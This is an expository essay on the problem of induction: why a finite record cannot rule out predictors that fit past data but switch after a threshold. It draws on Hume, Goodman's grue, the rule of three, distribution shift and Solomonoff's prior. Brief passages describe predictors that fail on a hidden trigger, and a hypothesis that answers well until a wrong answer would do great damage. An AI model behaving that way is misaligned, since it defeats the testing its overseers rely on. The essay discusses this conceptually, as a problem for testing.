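# Predictors that fit past data but fail after a time threshold, and why finite observation cannot rule them out

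## What a finite record of success does and does not show

Induction is the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. A surgeon whose last hundred operations went well expects the next one to go well, and an almanac lists the positions of the planets for future nights. The problem of induction is what, if anything, justifies this step. David Hume gave the problem its classic form in 1739. According to the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, every such inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume found no argument for that assumption. Logic alone cannot establish it, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Arguing that the assumption will keep working because it has worked so far is circular, since that argument already relies on the assumption.

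Suppose a rule has predicted every past observation correctly. Some other rule fits all of those observations equally well but makes different predictions after some later time T. Because the two rules have the same record, any reason to rely on the first rather than the second, good or bad, must come from something other than that record.

A predictor is any rule that takes the observations so far and gives a forecast, or a set of probabilities, for the next one. It may be a law of physics, a rule of thumb or a computer program. The observed history is the finite list of cases the predictor has been applied to, with their outcomes.

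### Building a predictor that fails late

For any rule p that has been right on the first n cases, and any number T larger than n, we can define a second rule, p_T, that gives the same answers as p through case T and different answers after that. Since all n observed cases come before case T, p_T has been right every time too. We call p_T a threshold predictor and p, which treats cases after T as it treated earlier ones, the continuing rule.

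Suppose a pump has started on each of 1,000 mornings. The continuing rule forecasts a start every morning from now on. A threshold predictor with T = 1,500 forecasts a start every morning up to the 1,500th and a failure every morning after that. T could also be 1,001 or a billion, and the departure from the continuing rule could be permanent, last one morning, or recur every Tuesday. Over just the ten mornings after T, 512 different sets of forecasts depart from that rule on the first morning, and each belongs to a threshold predictor with a perfect record on the 1,000 mornings observed.

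Observing for longer rules out more threshold predictors, but no number of mornings rules out all of them unless we know a deadline for the change. If the pump starts on morning 1,501, the predictor with T = 1,500 has erred, while those with T = 1,501 or later have not. Every threshold predictor will eventually err if the pump keeps starting, but on any given morning infinitely many have yet to do so. If we knew that any departure had to come by morning 5,000, observing 5,000 mornings would settle whether one occurs, but that deadline is itself a claim about mornings nobody has observed.

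The construction works for measured quantities as well. Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, took a falling body whose distance s below a fixed level fits

s = a + ut + ½gt²

at each of the instants t₁, t₂, …, tₙ at which someone measured it. Now add a term:

s = a + ut + ½gt² + (t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ) f(t)

At every measured instant one of the brackets is zero, so the added term is zero and the two laws agree exactly. At any other instant, s can take any value, depending on the choice of f. One more measurement rules out every f that gives the wrong value at that instant, but leaves infinitely many that give the right one. The laws can also disagree between two past measurements just as easily as after the last one.

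*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the same method in an example small enough to check by hand. An unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, sends 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The rules f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit these observations, but at x = 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9.

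Most people would bet on f₁. A learner's inductive bias is anything other than consistency with the observed cases that leads it to choose one rule over another. This is Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, from which Gordon and desJardins start. Jeffreys defended a bias towards the simplest law as the one most likely to predict correctly. Later theorists defined simplicity precisely as the length of the shortest program that produces the data (the data's Kolmogorov complexity). But Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" suggests that simplicity may depend on one's vocabulary.

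In Bayesian statistics the bias takes the form of a prior, the weight a hypothesis has before the data. Its posterior is the weight it has after them. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what then happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Two rules that gave the same probabilities to every observed case get the same multiplier, so

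posterior of p ÷ posterior of p_T = prior of p ÷ prior of p_T

for as long as the record stops short of case T + 1. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the continuing rule over one particular threshold predictor is still at 99 to 1 after a thousand successes, if T lies beyond them.

### When the world changes and when the predictor does

When forecasts are right up to T and wrong afterwards, either the world or the predictor may have changed, and the log of hits and misses is the same in both cases. For example, the pump's bearing may wear through on night 1,500 while the continuing rule keeps forecasting a start. Or the pump may be fine, but the forecasting program counts days in a field that overflows after 1,500, so it forecasts a failure every morning from then on.

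The second kind of predictor fails when a particular condition arises, rather than at a set time. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The correct rule fits all of these photographs, but so does a rule that gives the right animal when that pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. A classifier that had learned the second rule would misidentify the animal in the first photograph with a yellow top-left pixel, even though the animals themselves had not changed. *Distributional Shifts*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a more dangerous hypothesis, which gives the same answers as a good one until a moment when a wrong answer would do great damage.

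The owner of a predictor can check it for future failures by inspecting it and running it today on inputs that carry a possible trigger, such as next year's date or a yellow pixel. Nobody can run the world forward in the same way. Testing the predictor is still limited, because the tester has to think of the right input, and the list of possible triggers is as open-ended as the list of threshold predictors.

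Statisticians describe this with two distributions. The training distribution gives the probability of each case while a system learns, and the test distribution gives its probability when the system is later used. In covariate shift, one of two kinds of change that *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes, the mix of inputs changes over time. In concept shift, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, the rule that links inputs to outcomes changes. The yellow pixel is a covariate shift. The worn bearing can be described either way. It looks like a concept shift because the same pump on the same sort of morning now gives a different outcome. But if the inputs include the state of the bearing, or just the date, one fixed rule covers the whole run, and the mornings after T are inputs that never came up in training.

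### What n successes establish

A finite record eliminates every rule that has already erred, which can be nearly all of them. In the example with 19 numbers, three observations eliminate all but one in every 6,859 possible functions.

With a further assumption it also bounds the error rate. Suppose that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution, so that a given predictor has the same chance q of erring on each. The chance of n correct forecasts in a row is then (1 − q)ⁿ. The larger q is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and the 95% upper limit is the value of q at which a clean record would have had a chance of only 5%:

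(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For n = 1,000 the limit is 0.003, or three errors per thousand cases. The exact formula, q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 0.00299. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small medical trials with no adverse event. A predictor that errs 1% of the time would make no errors in 1,000 cases about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that errs 0.1% of the time would do so more than a third of the time. A clean record of this length is therefore strong evidence against a 1% error rate but only weak evidence against a 0.1% rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a published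 series reports no complications.

The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that q lies below the limit. A statistician needs a prior to calculate that probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior can matter. In its example, doctors give a new contrast agent, a substance used in medical imaging, to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%, and a prior that spreads its weight evenly over all values of q gives almost the same limit. But the old agent caused reactions in about 15 patients in 10,000. A prior centred on that rate, with 95% of its weight below five times that rate, gives a posterior with 95% of its weight below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit the even prior gives for the same data.

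### Where the bound stops

A threshold predictor passes this test. If the past pattern continues after T, but the predictor permanently departs from it and is always wrong from then on, its error rate is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards. Its first thousand successes are not due to luck, and the limit of 0.003 is correct for the cases up to T.

The arithmetic is sound. The problem is the assumption that the same error rate, q, applies to both the record and future cases. If the error rate is q₁ up to T and q₂ after it, the chance of the observed record is (1 − q₁)ⁿ. This does not depend on q₂, so the record is equally likely whatever q₂ is. The same is true of any longer record that ends before T.

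*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a practical setting, asking when a developer has tested an AI system enough. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the rate being estimated can change arbitrarily from one draw to the next. Their guarantee avoids this difficulty because it concerns the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not yet turned up. While the distribution stays fixed, that chance cannot rise as testing goes on, so an upper limit on its past value also limits its future value. The guarantee can also cover tests on a different mix of tasks from the one users will bring, but only if the tester knows how much more likely each task is in use than in testing, and that ratio has a ceiling.

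If the training and test distributions partly overlap, past success gives a partial guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues measure the overlap with a number r, such that every event that matters is at least r times as likely in training as in the test. An error rate of q in the test then implies an error rate of at least rq in training, so the rule of three's limit on the test error rate loosens from 3/n to 3/(rn). After 1,000 straight successes, the limit is 3% for r = 0.1 and 30% for r = 0.01. At r = 0.003 it reaches 100%, which means the successes no longer rule out any test error rate. Similarly, the theorem that Aaronson and colleagues prove requires a number of training cases that grows roughly in proportion to 1/r, and it gives no guarantee at r = 0.

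If the date counts as part of each case, every forecast about the future has zero overlap with the past, because no training case has a future date. Assuming that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones therefore means assuming that the date makes no difference, and the continuing rule and the threshold predictor differ on this point.

Out-of-distribution generalisation means predicting well on cases that come from a different distribution from the training cases. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* defines the task over time, where a learner trains on cases up to T and is scored by its average expected loss on the cases after T. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence*, a predictor's error under the later distribution Q is its error under the training distribution P plus an extra term, Δ. More data from P improve the estimate of the error under P, but they do not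 determine Δ, which depends on how Q relates to P. That relation has to be assumed. The label "out-of-distribution" does not supply the assumption, because, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it marks a mismatch without specifying what has changed.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) models a world that switches between calm and crisis, and proves that training only on calm periods leaves a penalty that no amount of calm data removes. On ten stock indices, the penalty had a correlation of 0.729 with the actual gap in performance when the researchers calculated it from the share of crisis periods that later occurred. When they estimated it from the training data alone, the correlation dropped to 0.084, even though calm and crisis were easy to tell apart in the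 data.

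## The view that the data never favour the continuing rule

On the most sceptical view, preferring the continuing rule to a threshold predictor requires an assumption that no observation supports. These sceptics agree that evidence eliminates rules. But they hold that it gives no reason to prefer one surviving rule to another, so every forecast past T rests on a preference the forecaster already had.

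### Hume's circle

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume asked what reasoning takes us from "bread like this has nourished me" to "bread like this will nourish me". Bread of a certain colour and texture has nourished us before, so we expect the next loaf that looks like it to do the same. But whether it does depends on properties we cannot see, and these could differ between two loaves that look the same.

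Logic cannot prove that a past pattern will continue, since we can imagine without contradiction that something falls from the clouds looking exactly like snow but tastes of salt. Reasoning from experience already assumes that new cases resemble old ones, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Uniformity Principle. Anyone who defends the principle by pointing to experience is, in Hume's words, "going in a circle".

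The circle is easy to miss when someone defends betting on the pump's pattern continuing by pointing out that this bet has won every morning so far. Betting on the threshold predictor with T = 1,500 has also won every morning, so the original problem applies to betting policies as well as to predictors.

Hume argued that more cases do not help either. He asked what process of reasoning could draw a conclusion from a hundred similar instances that it could not draw from one. He attributed people's growing confidence to custom. After seeing flame and heat together many times, they expect heat when they see flame. He did not suggest that people stop relying on such inferences. He wrote that he was "quite satisfied" as an agent, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference.

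Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant to conclude that induction is unjustified. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction, his argument first establishes that no chain of reasoning supports inductive inferences. Concluding that induction is unjustified requires a further premise, that an inference without such reasoning is unjustified. Some recent commentators think Hume stopped before that step, but the sceptical view of the continuing rule depends on it.

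### Grue and bleen

Another weakness of the Uniformity Principle is that it does not specify in which respects the future should resemble the past. Nelson Goodman exploited this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). For some future time t, he defined the word "grue" to apply to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.

Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green. All were examined before t, so all are also grue. If seeing instances of a pattern supports the pattern, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

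No emerald has to change colour for this to happen. Timothy Chow, who compared the wording of Goodman's definitions across editions, thinks many paraphrases obscure this point. If all emeralds are grue, miners happen to find the green ones before t and only blue ones later. Goodman later corrected the misreading that emeralds change colour, and added that basically the same riddle arises if "grue" applies to moments in the life of a single object, which is the version that fits the pump. The replacement property need not be a colour. Goodman's word "grund" applies to things examined before t if they are green and to other things if they are round, so our green emeralds also support the forecast that later ones will be round.

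It is tempting to dismiss "grue" as a trick word because its definition mentions a time. Goodman's answer uses a partner word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green:

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| All other things | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" in terms of those words. For that person, "green" applies to things examined before t if they are grue and to all other things if they are bleen, so the definition of "green" mentions a time. A ban on words whose definitions mention a time would therefore rule out "grue" for us and "green" for them, and we would still need a reason to start from our vocabulary.

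Which rule counts as continuing depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. A forecaster who predicts "grue" for every emerald is a threshold predictor in our vocabulary, because the prediction switches from "green" to "blue" at t. In the vocabulary of "grue" and "bleen", that forecaster always makes the same prediction, while one who always predicts "green" switches from "grue" to "bleen" at t.

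Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, reconstructs the general argument before attacking it. According to this argument, any formal virtue we find in "green" has a counterpart for "grue", because the definitions of grue terms from green terms, and of green terms from grue terms, are identical except that the words are swapped. This also answers the objection that a green emerald before t and a green emerald after t have the same colour, while two grue ones do not. A speaker of the grue language can define a matching "same" that holds between the two grue stones.

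### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was to look at how the words had been used. People have often projected "green", meaning they have used it to predict unexamined cases from examined ones, and many of those predictions have come true. Hardly anyone has projected "grue". Goodman called "green" the better entrenched predicate, and held that when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should project the one with the better entrenched predicates. Goodman (1984) later described this requirement as "right categorization", under which an induction that uses the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion turns out to be true.

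Under entrenchment, "green" is preferred to "grue" only because people have used it more. Before t, predictions that emeralds would be grue would have been exactly as accurate as predictions that they would be green, and a community that had always spoken of grue things would, by Goodman's rule, be right to go on projecting "grue". Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, raises the worry that our entrenched vocabulary might reflect "an arbitrary historical contingency". Entrenchment then describes a habit, much as Hume's appeal to custom did, without giving any reason to think the habit will work after t. Goodman might not have minded, since he was looking for principles that make sense of the inferences people actually accept, but this is a serious gap for someone deciding whether to rely on a predictor past T.

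The philosopher W. V. Quine tried to fill this gap by appealing to evolution. In Buckner's summary, Quine thought that green things strike us as similar because our ancestors survived by noticing properties of that kind, so our sense of similarity would be no accident. But if t is still to come, all of those ancestors lived before it. A creature that sorted its food by grue would have made the same choices as one that sorted by green, so natural selection could not have favoured either over the other.

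Buckner also points out that Quine offered only a practical reason to trust the categories that feel natural, and did not show that others fail. Buckner cites some evidence that others can succeed. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, image classifiers trained only on pictures altered to fool such systems still did well on new, unaltered pictures. The classifiers had apparently picked up features that predict the right label but that people cannot see. The categories that feel natural to people are therefore at best an incomplete guide to which patterns carry over to new cases.

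### Counting the rules that fit

Hume observed that we can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf of bread will not nourish us. This rules out a proof that it will, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it does not rule out a proof that it probably will. A natural way to look for such a proof is to list every rule that fits the data and see which forecast most of them give.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no forecast wins this count. Suppose an unknown function takes n possible inputs, assigns each of them one of k possible outputs, and has revealed its output at m of the inputs. Then:

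- the number of functions that fit all m observations is k^(n−m);
- for any unobserved input and any of the k outputs, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that output there.

We can prove this by counting the functions that fit the data. Their values are fixed at the m observed inputs, and at each of the other n − m inputs they can independently take any of k values, so there are k^(n−m) of them. If we fix the value at one unobserved input, k^(n−m−1) of these functions remain, whichever value we choose, so the same number of functions predict each possible output there.

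For the pump, k is 2 because it either starts or fails each morning. Of the 1,024 possible histories of the next ten mornings, half begin with a start and half with a failure.

In the example with arithmetic modulo 19, n and k are both 19, and the function has sent 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. That leaves 19¹⁶ possible functions, about 288 quintillion. Each of the 19 possible values at 0 comes from 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion. The rules f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which give 0 and 9 there, are two of the functions that fit. Each value at 0 is still equally common if we allow only polynomials of degree three or less. Exactly 19 of these pass through the three points, namely x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) for c from 0 to 18. At 0 they give 9c modulo 19, which takes each of the 19 values once.

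A statistician might reply that f₁ deserves more trust because it comes from a small family. There are only 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀ modulo 19, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Two points determine a line, so if outputs were random, a third point would have only a 1 in 19 chance of falling on it. A large family can fit almost any data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

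Ebtekar and colleagues answer with another family, x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members, including f₂. Two points again fix the coefficients, and the third point again agrees. If the true function is f₁, the learner who uses lines does well and the one who uses the other family does badly. If it is f₂, the opposite happens. The second family was chosen to suit the data, but a person who had chosen it beforehand would have passed the same test. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe general rule either. It does very badly on the function that gives 0 for inputs up to 9 and gives 10 for larger inputs, which most people would call simple and which itself switches at a threshold.

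The counting argument still applies if we hold back some data as a test. A fitting function picked at random will match five further observations with probability 1 in 19⁵, or about 1 in 2.5 million. If we keep drawing until one passes, that function is right on eight inputs, but its values on the remaining eleven are still completely random.

The theorem is about numbers of functions, however, and we can turn those numbers into probabilities only by giving every function the same prior weight. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a Bayesian who starts with this prior assigns probability 1/k to every output at every unobserved input, however much data comes in. The prior treats the outputs at different inputs as independent random draws, so it is less neutral than it may look. For the pump, it amounts to believing that each morning's outcome is a fair coin flip, and that 1,000 starts in a row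 were a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

So the count shows that anyone who expects the pump to start tomorrow began by giving more weight to some functions than to others, not that the pump is as likely to fail as to start.

### Learning the bias from past problems

In practice, people justify a bias by its results. Simple laws have worked well in physics for centuries, so a physicist with a new problem tries a simple law first. That past success seems to be evidence for the bias itself, collected from other problems.

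Ebtekar and colleagues show that the count applies here too. A hypothetical learner has faced 100 problems like the one above, each with 19 inputs and 19 outputs. We can generously assume that the learner eventually saw the complete function every time, and that the function was always a straight line. The learner now wants to conclude that the 101st function will also be a line.

There are 19¹⁹ possible functions, so we can give each one a code number. The learner's history is then also a function, from problem numbers to solution codes. The learner has seen 100 of its values and must predict the next. By the counting theorem, the histories that fit those values are divided equally among all 19¹⁹ possible solutions to problem 101, only 361 of which are lines. In general, if the learner has seen m of N problems, k^((N−m)n) histories fit, and k^((N−m−1)n) of them have any given function as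 the next solution.

This is Hume's circle in arithmetical form. How the learner acquired the bias does not matter, so long as the process used only past problems. Learning how to learn biases leads to the same count again.

It also answers Quine's appeal to evolution. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives the day only if it returns that day's input unchanged. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so all survivors handle those correctly. The fourth day's input is new. If every function was equally common at the start, selection changes the population exactly as Bayes' rule updates a uniform prior, and 1 in 19 of the survivors will live through the fourth day, the same proportion as on any other day with a new input.

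The survivors do better than chance only if the starting population favoured functions like the one the environment rewards. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started this way, because simple molecular machinery computes some functions much more easily than others. They also defend a bias towards short programs. But they dispute that experience could have supplied the first bias.

### Whether green and grue are rivals at all

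Unlike the counting theorem, Goodman's symmetry argument depends on the choice of vocabulary, and Norton thinks it defeats itself. The argument requires green/blue and grue/bleen to be perfectly symmetrical. Norton asks what it would take for that symmetry to extend beyond the four definitions to everything else we know.

Physicists often meet pairs of descriptions that are symmetrical in this way, and usually conclude that both describe the same facts. Norton's example is a universe that doubles in size overnight. If all lengths and durations double while all masses halve, the speed of light and Planck's constant keep their numerical values, and apart from gravity, which Norton sets aside, we could not use any law of physics to detect the change. An emerald that used to reflect green light at 550 terahertz now reflects infrared light at 275, but every prism, colour chart and clock has changed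 to match. Norton sees no reason to say that anything happened, because both descriptions are of the same world in different systems of units.

The same goes for a complete science rewritten in terms of grue. If every fact in our science has an exact counterpart in the rewritten version, "all emeralds are green" in one and "all emeralds are grue" in the other may state the same fact. If they do, a theory of induction does not need to choose between them. Anyone who thinks they differ must identify a difference that neither science can express.

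The symmetry does not hold in ordinary life. Norton illustrates this with imaginary emeralds shaped like left or right hands. A stone is "reft-handed" if somebody examined it before t and it is right-handed, or if nobody did and it is left-handed. A glove that fits one right-handed stone fits any other, but a glove that fits a reft-handed stone examined before t will not fit one that wasn't. To remove this difference, Norton has to put each emerald in a separate universe, with no way to carry a glove between them.

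This refutes the idea that choosing between green and grue is only a choice of words, but it helps less with threshold predictors. A pump that starts on morning 1,501 and one that fails are different in any vocabulary, so the continuing rule and its rival are real competitors, and choosing between them takes a further fact. For emeralds, Norton's further fact is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour. He supports this with more inductions, in gemology and chemistry, but a sceptic can reply that the gems examined so far also fit a grue version of that generalisation. Norton accepts that his argument does not solve the old problem of how to choose among the possible continuations of a pattern. He claims only that Goodman added no new obstacle, except for theories that let us project any predicate from its instances.

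### An asymmetry that does not depend on language

Bayesians usually deal with grue by giving it a low prior. Critics reply that this merely restates the prejudice against grue in numbers. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth tries to derive the low prior from assumptions that mention no preferred colour words.

Suppose we know that one of two emeralds is green and the other is blue, and we are about to examine them in random order. We have no reason to expect the green one first, so we should give both orders the same probability. Neth traces this judgement to two assumptions. One is random sampling, meaning that every order of examination is equally likely. The other is that green is "observation-independent", meaning that learning which stones are green tells us nothing about when we will examine them. Together they imply exchangeability, which means that any two sequences with the same number of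 green stones are equally probable.

Exchangeability puts a ceiling on grue. If we will examine n emeralds in all, "all emeralds are grue" means that the first k are green and the other n − k are blue. That is one particular arrangement of k green stones among n places. There are

C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!)

such arrangements, all equally probable, so the prior of all-grue cannot be higher than 1/C(n, k). With five green stones out of ten, the ceiling is 1/252, and with five out of fifty it is 1/2,118,760. "All emeralds are green" has only one arrangement and no ceiling. If we also think that every number of green stones from zero to ten is equally likely, all-green begins at 1/11 and all-grue at 1/(11 × 252). After five green stones the odds are still 252 to 1 in favour of all-green, since both hypotheses predicted those stones.

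A follower of Goodman will want to reverse the argument, assuming exchangeability for grue and deriving a ceiling on the probability that all emeralds are green. Neth replies that exchangeability for grue does not follow from random sampling. Suppose we observe one emerald before the threshold and one after, and are 60% sure that both are blue and 40% sure that both are green. In grue terms, two blue emeralds are a bleen one followed by a grue one, and two green emeralds are a grue one followed by a bleen one. Exchangeability for grue would require us to give these two outcomes the same probability, but random sampling is compatible with thinking blue more likely.

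The angel example also shows the difference. If we learn that a particular stone is green, it is still equally likely to come first or second. If we learn that it is grue, then either it comes first and is green, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or it comes second and is blue, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance that it comes second is therefore 0.3/0.5, or 60%. This holds whichever pair of words we learned as children, because it concerns how learning one fact changes the probability of another.

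Neth concedes that the axioms of probability allow a determined sceptic to believe that grue is the observation-independent property. But that sceptic must then think that the colour of a randomly drawn stone carries information about when it was drawn, which is a strange belief about the world and more than a different way of talking. Neth does not prove that the belief is false, and suggests that our own view may have no deeper ground than that this is how we reason.

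Exchangeability alone is also not enough to favour the continuing rule. Suppose someone is certain that exactly one of 1,000 emeralds is blue, and thinks each is equally likely to be the blue one. Their beliefs satisfy exchangeability, but after seeing 999 green stones they are certain that the last one will be blue. To favour the continuing rule, we need a further assumption about how many of the stones are likely to be green. The equal weights used above, for example, would put the chance that the last stone is green at 1,000 in 1,001.

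Random sampling is the harder condition to meet when the cases arrive one after another. Neth notes that if green emeralds were lighter and lay nearer the surface, miners would find them first, and a run of green stones would be a poor guide to the ones below. The pump's mornings cannot be drawn at random, since nobody can sample morning 1,501 before morning 2. Treating them as exchangeable means assuming that a pump's age does not affect whether it starts, and a mechanic who has seen bearings wear out would reject that assumption.

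## The view that short programs make a late switch improbable

Treating the pump's mornings as exchangeable gives almost no weight to threshold predictors. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every rule a computer can follow, including all threshold predictors, and halves that weight for each extra bit in the rule's program. A program for a threshold predictor has to specify T, so it is usually longer than a program for the continuing rule. On this view, the extra length is the reason to favor the continuing rule.

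### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer, which is a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a program only needs an instruction to print 1 and the number of repetitions. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. There are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the 2^1,000,000 possible results can be printed by a program that short.

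No program can compute K(x) for every x. Finding a short program that outputs x gives an upper limit on K(x), but shorter candidates may still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever finish.

The programs here are self-delimiting, meaning that the computer can tell where each one ends, so no program is the beginning of another. If we flip a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). Two different programs cannot both come up, so these chances add up to at most 1. Because of this bound, known as Kraft's inequality, we can use 2^(−ℓ) as a program's prior weight.

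Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the chance that a universal computer fed with coin flips prints something that starts with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x

The sum counts only the part of each program that the computer must read to print x. The predicted probability that the next outcome is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Programs whose output contradicts the observations drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes this as combining Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits.

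The equal weights in the counting argument amounted to flipping a coin for each outcome, whereas Solomonoff flips a coin for each bit of the program that generates the outcomes. If ℓ is the length in bits of a short program that prints ones forever, a thousand starts in a row have a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ) under M, compared with 2^(−1000) under equal weights. The same lower bound of 2^(−ℓ) holds for a million starts.

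### A limit on total error

Suppose the outcomes follow a computable rule, and the shortest program that prints them all has k bits. That program alone contributes 2^(−k) to M, so M gives the record a probability of at least 2^(−k), however long the record becomes. This probability is also the product of the probabilities that M gave to each outcome in turn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

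−log₂ M(x₁) − log₂ M(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ M(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) ≤ k

Each term is the log loss of one forecast. It is 0 if M gave the actual outcome a probability of 1, one bit if M gave it 1/2, and about ten bits if M gave it 1 in 1,000. Since the total cannot exceed k, M can give the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less at most k times. If the shortest program is 100 bits long, this happens at most 100 times in an infinite sequence.

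Hutter gives a similar limit for sources that involve chance. If a source μ produces outcomes with computable probabilities, the expected squared distance between M's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, is at most K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ), up to a constant. Hutter adds that no predictor could do much better in general, because a counting argument shows that for most sources a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. In practice, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), extrapolation succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it.

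The same arithmetic limits how much any other machine can outperform M. For example, a machine built to print only zeros predicts an all-zero string better than M does. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives that M's total log loss exceeds that of any other machine by less than the length of a program that makes the universal computer imitate that machine.

### What a switch costs

We can turn a program for the continuing rule into one for a threshold predictor by adding the shortest program for T and a fixed routine that reverses the forecasts after case T. This lengthens the program by K(T) bits plus a constant.

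There is no much cheaper way. If we run the two programs side by side and count until their outputs differ, we recover T. The two programs and a short counting routine are therefore a description of T, and cannot be shorter than K(T) in total. For the pump, the continuing program is only a few instructions long, so the threshold program has to supply nearly all of those bits. Up to a constant factor,

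weight of the threshold predictor ÷ weight of the continuing rule ≈ 2^(−K(T))

Hutter gives an upper limit for K(T) of log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T, plus a constant. The first term is the number of binary digits in T, and the second is the number of bits needed to tell the computer how many digits to read. For T = 1,500 the formula gives about 17 bits. If we ignore the constants, the odds are about 130,000 to 1 in favour of the continuing rule. As shown earlier with Bayes' rule, a record of successes shorter than T cannot change those odds, so the preference for the continuing rule comes entirely from the prior.

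There are infinitely many threshold predictors, but their combined weight is finite because, by Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^(−K(T)) add up to at most 1 over all values of T. Each morning on which the pump starts eliminates another threshold predictor, so the combined weight of the remaining ones shrinks towards zero, while the continuing rule keeps its weight.

### Laplace's rule

An older answer to the same question gives a useful comparison. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated each case as a flip of a coin with an unknown bias, and gave every bias from 0 to 1 equal weight. After n successes and no failures, the probability of a failure next is then

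1/(n + 2)

Laplace thought the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so the rule put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. The same rule gave the figure of 1,000 in 1,001 for the last emerald.

The probability of a long run of further successes is much lower. After n successes, the probability that the next k cases will all be successes is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 1,000 starts, the chance of another 1,000 without a failure is only about 50%. The chance that the pump will never fail is zero, however long the record, because the equal weights give no positive weight to a bias of exactly 1. Hutter repairs this by putting half the prior weight on that value. After 1,000 starts, the chance of a failure the next morning drops from 1 in 1,002 to 1 in 1,002², or about one in a million, and the chance that the pump will always start rises to 1,001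 in 1,002.

Both versions assume that the bias is the same every morning. Neither includes the hypothesis that the pump starts reliably until morning 1,500 and then fails, so their confident predictions about the future result partly from that assumption. Hutter calls it "more than questionable" to model sunrises as independent draws with a fixed bias, and considers a computable process a more plausible assumption.

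### Magic numbers

Under Solomonoff's prior, the chance of a break depends on which case comes next. Hutter proved that after n ones in a row,

M(0 | 1ⁿ) ≈ 2^(−K(n))

where the two sides agree up to a constant factor that is the same for every n.

The probability is at least this large because, for any program that prints n ones, we can build a partner that runs the original, stops it after n outputs and then prints a zero. Each partner is longer than its original by K(n) bits plus a constant, so together the partners have about 2^(−K(n)) times the weight of the originals.

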